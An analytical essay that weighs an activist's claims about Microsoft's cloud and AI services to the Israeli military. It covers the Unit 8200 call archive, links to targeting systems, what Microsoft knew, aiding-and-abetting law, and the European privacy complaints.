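The figures of 200 and 64 can both be right, since the reporters chose different starting points and may have counted different products. But neither outlet published the starting amount. If the military spent $1,000 a month on these tools before the war, 200 times as much is $200,000 a month, which a medium-sized company might spend. If it spent $100,000 a month, the new total is $20 million a month. The military began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so part of the baseline was probably close to zero, and almost any serious use would have produced a very large ratio.

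Storage grew much less in percentage terms, doubling to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. But here the AP gave a quantity, which is a better guide to scale than any of the ratios.

These numbers don't show what the military did with the tools. A translation service, for example, can process intercepted calls or suppliers' invoices. Davies and Abraham wrote that the documents did not specify how the military used Azure's AI, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI's models had supported combat or intelligence work. Use rose during the heaviest bombing, which suggests a link to combat, but an army's non-combat work also increases during a war.

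*US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, the Irish Examiner's version of the AP's story and the fullest one, describes a three-year, $133 million agreement that began in 2021 and made Israel's defence ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The military held at least 635 subscriptions under the names of units, bases or secret projects. In *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, published by SecurityWeek, the AP recalled that it had tied several of them to Unit 8200.

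Between October 2023 and June 2024, according to Davies and Abraham, the ministry also agreed to buy 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy from Microsoft for about $10 million, equivalent to roughly a dozen engineers working full time over those months. Some of this support helped Unit 8200 and Unit 9900, which analyses images, use cloud systems. Microsoft was therefore providing more than storage, although the number of hours doesn't show what the engineers worked on.

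The most senior person to speak on the record is Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit. She told a conference in 2024 that the ground invasion had overloaded the army's own systems, and that cloud companies had then given it "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on the screen behind her. Her statement confirms that commercial clouds helped the war effort, but she named no company, so it doesn't show what Azure contributed.

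### Search and the targeting systems

The evidence for the search step is testimony from people who did the work. The intelligence officer who spoke to the AP said he relied on Azure to find terms and patterns in huge collections of text, such as a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document. He said Azure could also find passages in which people gave each other directions, which he could then check against the military's own AI systems to pinpoint a location. His account is specific, first-hand and plausible, and it fits what The Guardian's sources said about officers retrieving old calls, but no published document supports it.

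That officer was also the source for the link between the surveillance data and targeting. In February 2025 the AP, citing him, reported that this material "can then be cross-checked" against the targeting systems the military runs in-house, and that the checking works in both directions. In September the AP wrote, in an article carried by SecurityWeek, that the intelligence "is then cross-checked" with those systems. The later wording describes a routine practice rather than a capability, but the September article gave no new evidence for the change.

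According to an officer who used Lavender, one of those in-house systems, it gives each person a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, based on intelligence that includes family ties and intercepted calls. If some of those calls came from the archive, data on Azure would have helped to put people on a target list. That is a reasonable inference, but no source has described calls being transferred from the archive to Lavender. Grim and Ahmed wrote that it is not known which companies powered Lavender, and The Guardian said only that officers used the cloud archive "alongside" the tools that recommend targets.

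Material stored on Azure can also contribute to an air strike without Lavender. An analyst can search the archive, find a useful call, and report it to the people planning an attack. Unit 8200 sources told The Guardian that intelligence from the archive had been used to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. This supports Nasr's case more directly than any evidence about AI scores, because a person reads the material and acts on it.

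### Approval and strike

Human approval comes next, and the Israeli military relies heavily on this step when defending its methods. A soldier who worked with the targeting systems told the AP that AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even if he lives elsewhere, so someone has to confirm who is inside before the military hits it.

Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who spent ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, doubts that human review of targets always works. He told the AP that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single air strike, and that with AI the military now approves hundreds a week. He said officers may trust the machine out of laziness or fear of contradicting it and being wrong. Mimran spoke on the record and knows the process, but faster approval is not always worse, and he gave no figures for how often officers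 reject proposed targets.

In any case, if an officer approves a strike because of a recording from Azure, the recording has still contributed to the strike, just as an informer's tip would have.

The evidence about air strikes rests on three Unit 8200 sources, who told The Guardian that the archive had helped officers prepare deadly strikes. One said that when planners wanted to hit a person in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. The source did not explain why. The officers may have wanted to confirm the target's location or to estimate how many civilians were nearby, a precaution the laws of war encourage. Either purpose would make Azure part of the planning, but estimating civilian numbers would fit the military's claim that its technology reduces civilian deaths.

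The accounts of three anonymous people are limited evidence for so serious a charge, but there are reasons to believe them. They worked in the unit, the officer cited by the AP gave a compatible account, and not all of the 11 sources were critics of the project. Several insisted that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, which people trying to embarrass the army would probably have left out.

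None of these investigations traced any strike to a specific recording on Azure. The AP examined one strike, in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed Hoda Hijazi's three daughters and her mother as the family fled by car. An intelligence officer said AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years, and a second source confirmed that this strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Nobody connected Microsoft's products to the attack, and the AP's sources said AI's part in an error is extremely hard to isolate because officers combine AI with so much other intelligence.

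The archive began in the West Bank. The Unit 8200 sources said some in the unit claimed that colleagues had used it there to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killing them after the fact. One officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone but lacks a good enough reason, the archive is "where they find the excuse".

### Where Nasr goes further than the reporting

Nasr's account of storage, transcription and translation matches these reports closely. So does his remark about justifying West Bank killings afterwards.

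He is less careful with some details. He described the 13.6 petabytes as surveillance data, but the AP's figure covers everything the military stored on Microsoft's servers. He said that Azure ran the military's "target bank". The leaked documents show that Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets, used Microsoft products, which Davies and Abraham identified as communications and messaging systems. They did not report that the databases themselves were on Azure. In September 2025 he said that Microsoft sends workers into naval, air and ground units, where they behave "as if they were soldiers". That description comes from a Unit 8200 officer, who was talking about developers he had worked with on a surveillance system before the war.

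The most important difference concerns the targeting systems, which Nasr says run partly on Microsoft's AI and "determine" whom to kill. The AP called the systems Israel's own, and no outlet has shown that they run on Microsoft's AI. "Determine" also leaves out the officers who approve each strike, though if Mimran is right about how those officers work, the word is less of an exaggeration than the military would admit. Dropping both claims would do little harm to his argument, which depends only on the narrower claim that officers used calls stored on Azure to choose and plan strikes. The Guardian's three sources support that claim.

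Nasr told the AP in February 2025 that "cloud and AI are the bombs and bullets of the 21st century". The officers who spoke to reporters, however, described a tool for finding people and listening to them. That is closer to surveillance equipment than to a weapon, though armies need both.

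## What Microsoft knew, and whether a partial cut-off is enough

Nasr condemns Microsoft for selling to the Israeli military after seeing evidence of killing, so the timing matters. Microsoft certainly had detailed allegations by August 2025. What it knew in the four years before that, and who inside the company knew it, is still disputed.

### The 2021 meeting

In November 2021 Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. According to +972 Magazine, Sariel won Nadella's support for a customized, segregated area of Azure. Leaked Microsoft documents indicate that Nadella called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it. The unit told Microsoft it wanted to move up to 70 per cent of its data, including top secret material, to Azure.

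By early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were in daily contact, and some of the Microsoft engineers had served in the unit. In 2023, Microsoft expected the partnership to earn it hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Microsoft's spokesperson told +972 that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its purpose was cybersecurity, and that the company had never been aware of the unit using its services to collect civilians' calls. The spokesperson also denied that Microsoft's leaders had supported such a project.

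The documents are good evidence that Nadella backed a large storage project for Unit 8200, an intelligence agency. They don't show that anyone told him what the agency would store, and the summaries of the meeting don't mention Palestinians. But Unit 8200's job is to intercept communications, so a company that agrees to hold most of its data has an obvious reason to ask whose communications they are. The published evidence gives more support to the criticism that Nadella failed to ask than to the claim that he knew.

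The case against Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary is stronger. An anonymous intelligence source told +972 that the subsidiary's executives were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but knew the unit had run out of room for audio files. The source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", which is one person's view of what the executives must have understood.

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry also warned in an internal opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. There is no evidence that Microsoft saw the opinion, but its lawyers could have read the same laws.

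### The departure of Alon Haimovich

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary, would step down at the end of the month after four years in the post. The National reported that the announcement praised the subsidiary's growth. Halverson noted in *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* that neither Haimovich nor the company gave a reason, beyond Microsoft's remark that he would "embark on a new professional path". Microsoft has not publicly connected his departure to the Israeli military.

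Newspapers made that connection. The Israeli business daily Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that a Microsoft team had visited Israel and summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. It also reported that several managers responsible for governance had left, and that Microsoft France had temporarily taken over the subsidiary. Globes added that the inquiry had gone beyond Unit 8200 and found other use that Microsoft considered a breach of its terms. The article cites a source in the software market for part of this, and it is careless in at least one place, where it says that about 15,000 current and former employees protested around the 2025 Build conference. That is roughly seven times the number of signatures that Nasr claims for the campaign's petition.

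The Guardian reported that Haimovich had attended the 2021 meeting and later oversaw the relationship with Unit 8200. Other outlets' summaries of that report disagree about what the inquiry concluded. Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026) says the inquiry found that staff in Israel had not been transparent with the parent company. Daily Sabah and Aaj News' *Microsoft Israel head to step down amid military surveillance inquiry* (2026) say it examined whether they had been. The second version is safer because Microsoft has published no finding on the point. The Decoder noted that the company's June 2026 summary did not mention the departures.

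No Azure for Apartheid said it would not let Microsoft "scapegoat one or a handful of individuals", and claimed that Haimovich had worked closely with Nadella. "Scapegoat" is an odd word for a man Microsoft thanked in public, though it fits newspaper reports that local managers hid things from headquarters. If those reports are true, they help Nadella more than they help Microsoft, because courts often treat what senior employees learn in their jobs as their employer's knowledge, and Microsoft had chosen those managers to supervise the contracts.

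Nasr told Akram-Boshar (2026, *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech*) that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military were still in place, so a change of manager did not resolve the issue.

### Moral and legal complicity

Nasr's knife-seller comparison implies that Microsoft is morally complicit if it kept selling after it saw the evidence. To meet that test, he needs to show that Microsoft has evidence about the military customers it kept, but he does not need to prove what Nadella understood in 2021. If Globes is right, Microsoft's investigators found breaches by other units, and the company knows more about those customers than it has published. But a breach of Microsoft's terms does not necessarily involve a killing, and Globes did not describe any that did.

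The law asks for more. In December 2025 seven legal and advocacy organizations wrote to Nadella and Smith to warn them that they and the company could face civil and criminal liability. Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025) takes its definition of aiding and abetting from a 1998 judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A court applying it would have to find three things:

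1. Someone committed a crime under international law.
2. The accused gave practical help, encouragement or moral support that had a substantial effect on the crime.
3. The accused knew that this would assist the crime.

A prosecutor could accuse Microsoft of assisting a crime other than genocide, and one unlawful air strike could be enough. The International Criminal Court's 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, allege war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the prosecutor would have to identify the crime that Microsoft assisted, and no journalist has traced a particular strike to a recording on Azure.

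On the second element, the letter claims that the scale and speed of what it calls genocide would have been "impossible" without Microsoft. This is hard to believe, because Amazon and Google also sell cloud services to Israel, and one intelligence source thought it would have been cheaper for Unit 8200 to buy its own servers. The claim is also unnecessary, because the Yugoslavia tribunal did not require help to be indispensable. Microsoft therefore could not escape liability merely by showing that a rival would have provided the services instead.

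The letter is weakest on the third element. It lists court orders, arrest warrants, United Nations reports and employee protests that put Microsoft on notice. These prove that the company knew of grave accusations against the Israeli military, but not that it knew its own storage or translation services were helping to commit a crime. To show that, the letter relies on the engineers' daily contact with Unit 8200 and on Nadella's approval of the partnership, and therefore depends on the disputed account of what happened in 2021. The case for knowledge is much stronger from August 2025, because Microsoft had read The Guardian's report and then found evidence for parts of it.

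Selling a product with lawful uses is no defence if the seller knows the buyer is using it unlawfully. The letter cites the 1946 trial of Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Nazi concentration camps. A British military court convicted him and a colleague after prosecutors argued that both men knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. Nobody has produced comparably direct evidence of what any Microsoft executive knew.

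The International Criminal Court might be even harder to persuade. It tries individuals, not companies, and its founding treaty requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Microsoft's documents show an interest in revenue and prestige, which is far from wanting Palestinians to be killed.

Six months after the letter, the U.S. Supreme Court closed the most obvious route through American courts with its decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had accused the technology company Cisco of building surveillance tools that China used to identify and persecute them, an accusation closely parallel to the one against Microsoft. The court held that judges may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, an 18th-century law that human rights lawyers had relied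 on since 1980. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The letter had invoked both laws and cited in support an appeal court ruling that the Supreme Court reversed.

*U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says that such plaintiffs now face "far steeper odds". The ruling decides who may sue under those two laws but does not declare the conduct lawful. The letter's claims under state law, such as wrongful death, and its warnings about criminal prosecution rest on other grounds. Microsoft did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked it about the letter.

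### Where the genocide question stands

Nasr's short argument needs only a plausible accusation of genocide, which is much easier to establish than the genocide that his long argument asserts.

In January 2024, in South Africa's case against Israel, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza. It issued further orders in March and May. The judges found it plausible that Palestinians in Gaza had rights under the Genocide Convention that needed protection, and left the question of whether Israel had violated them for a later judgment. The Abolitionist Law Center overstates this finding in its letter, as others often do, by writing that the court found it "plausible" that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, who presided over the court in January, has since said publicly that it did not decide that the claim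 of genocide was plausible.

A UN commission of inquiry went further in September 2025, concluding after nearly two years of investigation that Israeli forces had committed genocide in Gaza. Amnesty International and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem have reached the same conclusion. Israel rejected the commission's report as distorted and false. The commission consists of independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, and its findings are not legally binding.

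On that basis, Nasr can say that the genocide accusation is serious and comes from people who have studied the evidence, but not that it is legally settled.

### What Microsoft still supplies

The Abolitionist Law Center lists the military units and systems it believes Microsoft continued to serve after the September 2025 cut-off. Its evidence for most of them is much older than the cut-off.

| Unit or system | What Microsoft reportedly supplies | Who says so, and when |
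|---|---|---|
| Mamram, the army's central computing unit | Cloud services and technical support | Davies and Abraham, January 2025 |
| Ofek, the air force unit that manages target databases | Communications and messaging | Davies and Abraham, January 2025 |
| Unit 81, which develops spy technology | Azure services and support | Davies and Abraham, January 2025 |
| Rolling Stone, a registry that tracks Palestinians' movements | Technology that maintains the registry | Davies and Abraham, January 2025 |
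| Al-Munasseq, the permit app | Azure hosting | A Microsoft whistleblower and Amnesty, December 2026 |

The letter calls these services "uninterrupted" because Microsoft had not announced their withdrawal, which was a fair inference in December 2025. By May 2026, Globes was reporting estimates that the military's computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple products such as desktop software. Nasr told Akram-Boshar in the same week that most of the contracts were still in place, and named Mamram, Ofek and units of the navy, air force and army as customers. Both accounts may be true, because a Windows licence counts as a contract just as an agreement to host an intelligence archive does. But if Globes is right, Nasr's count of contracts makes Microsoft's present role sound larger than it is.

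He also said that Microsoft was a partner in Israel's wars in Iran and southern Lebanon, but he gave no example of its technology being used in either.

Globes reported that the defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. In *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services*, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on 7 December that a coalition including several signatories of the first letter had sent Microsoft a second one. The coalition asked for the full findings on Unit 8200 and an independent investigation of all Israeli government contracts that might contribute to abuses. These requests suggest that it still regarded the relationship as substantial.

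### Ending every contract, or only some

Other critics of Microsoft ask for less than Nasr does. In *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty, Access Now and others in urging the company to suspend business that is "contributing to grave human rights abuses" by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The lawyers ask for more than these groups but less than Nasr. They want Microsoft to end anything that *potentially* contributes to violations.

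All of them would presumably stop Microsoft from hosting a system that helps to control Palestinians' movements unlawfully. They disagree about products such as antivirus software and email. Nasr would withdraw these from the military because of who the customer is, while Human Rights Watch would first ask what the products do. His petition also covers the Israeli government, so if it were applied literally, ministries that run hospitals and schools would lose Azure too.

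The narrower demand is easier to defend but harder to carry out. To suspend only the harmful services, Microsoft has to know which ones are harmful, and it has said it will not open customers' files to find out. Nasr's rule avoids this problem because Microsoft only has to know who the customer is. The lawyers' word "potentially" is a sensible compromise because it lets Microsoft suspend services on reasonable suspicion, without proof it may never be able to obtain, and keep providing those that pose no such risk.

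Cyber defence is the best test of the disagreement. A cyberattack on an Israeli power station or hospital could kill civilians without making anyone in Gaza safer. This is a serious objection to withdrawing all services, but it applies only to work that really is cyber defence. In August 2025 Microsoft told +972 that its engagement with Unit 8200 had been "based on strengthening cybersecurity", but its own later findings led it to disable some of the unit's services over mass surveillance. Microsoft may have believed its description, but outsiders now have good reason to ask for evidence when it calls most of its military work defensive.

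### Amazon, and the complaints in Europe

A second objection is that the military can take its data elsewhere. In September 2025 intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to Amazon (excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft later confirmed part of the story, telling The Irish Times that a customer it did not name had ended up storing the data with another provider (*Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing*, 2025).

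Nasr took the ease of moving the archive to another company as proof that the whole industry is complicit, but the move may have left Palestinians worse off. Globes reported that Amazon and Google were believed to have accepted terms under Project Nimbus that make it difficult for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, the archive has moved from a company that could cut it off to one that might not be able to. Microsoft might therefore have protected Palestinians better by keeping the unit as a customer and using its influence to restrain it, though there is no sign that it used its influence this way while the archive was on Azure.

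In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about how the data left Europe. The council submitted screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers, which it says show that the company raised the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer, allowing a bulk move from European servers to Israel that began on 7 August, the day after The Guardian's report. The council alleges that by the time Microsoft opened its inquiry on 15 August, the company had helped to put the evidence beyond the reach of European regulators.

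Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that the transfer was the customer's choice, and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. In the reply The Irish Times printed, Microsoft did not deny raising the limits. A cloud company might raise limits routinely for any large customer, so the important question is whether the staff who approved the change knew what was moving and why. At least some documents support No Azure for Apartheid's charge that Microsoft colluded in the move, but they don't establish a motive. The two sides also disagree about where the data went, though their accounts are compatible if the other provider keeps it in Israel.

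Privacy law suits this dispute better than the law on aiding and abetting, because a regulator can act without deciding whether anyone committed genocide or whether a recording led to a death. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of annual worldwide revenue, or about $11.3 billion based on Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion. Microsoft could argue that it only processed the data on the ministry's instructions. The Abolitionist Law Center says European law would still have required the company to tell the ministry immediately if it thought those instructions were unlawful.

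The Irish regulator said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint, and it appears to have announced no decision in the year since. The Dutch regulator has now also received a complaint, about the permit app. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the whistleblower's documents link the app to data at Microsoft's centre in Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. Unlike the phone-call data, that data may still be in Europe, where a regulator could inspect it.
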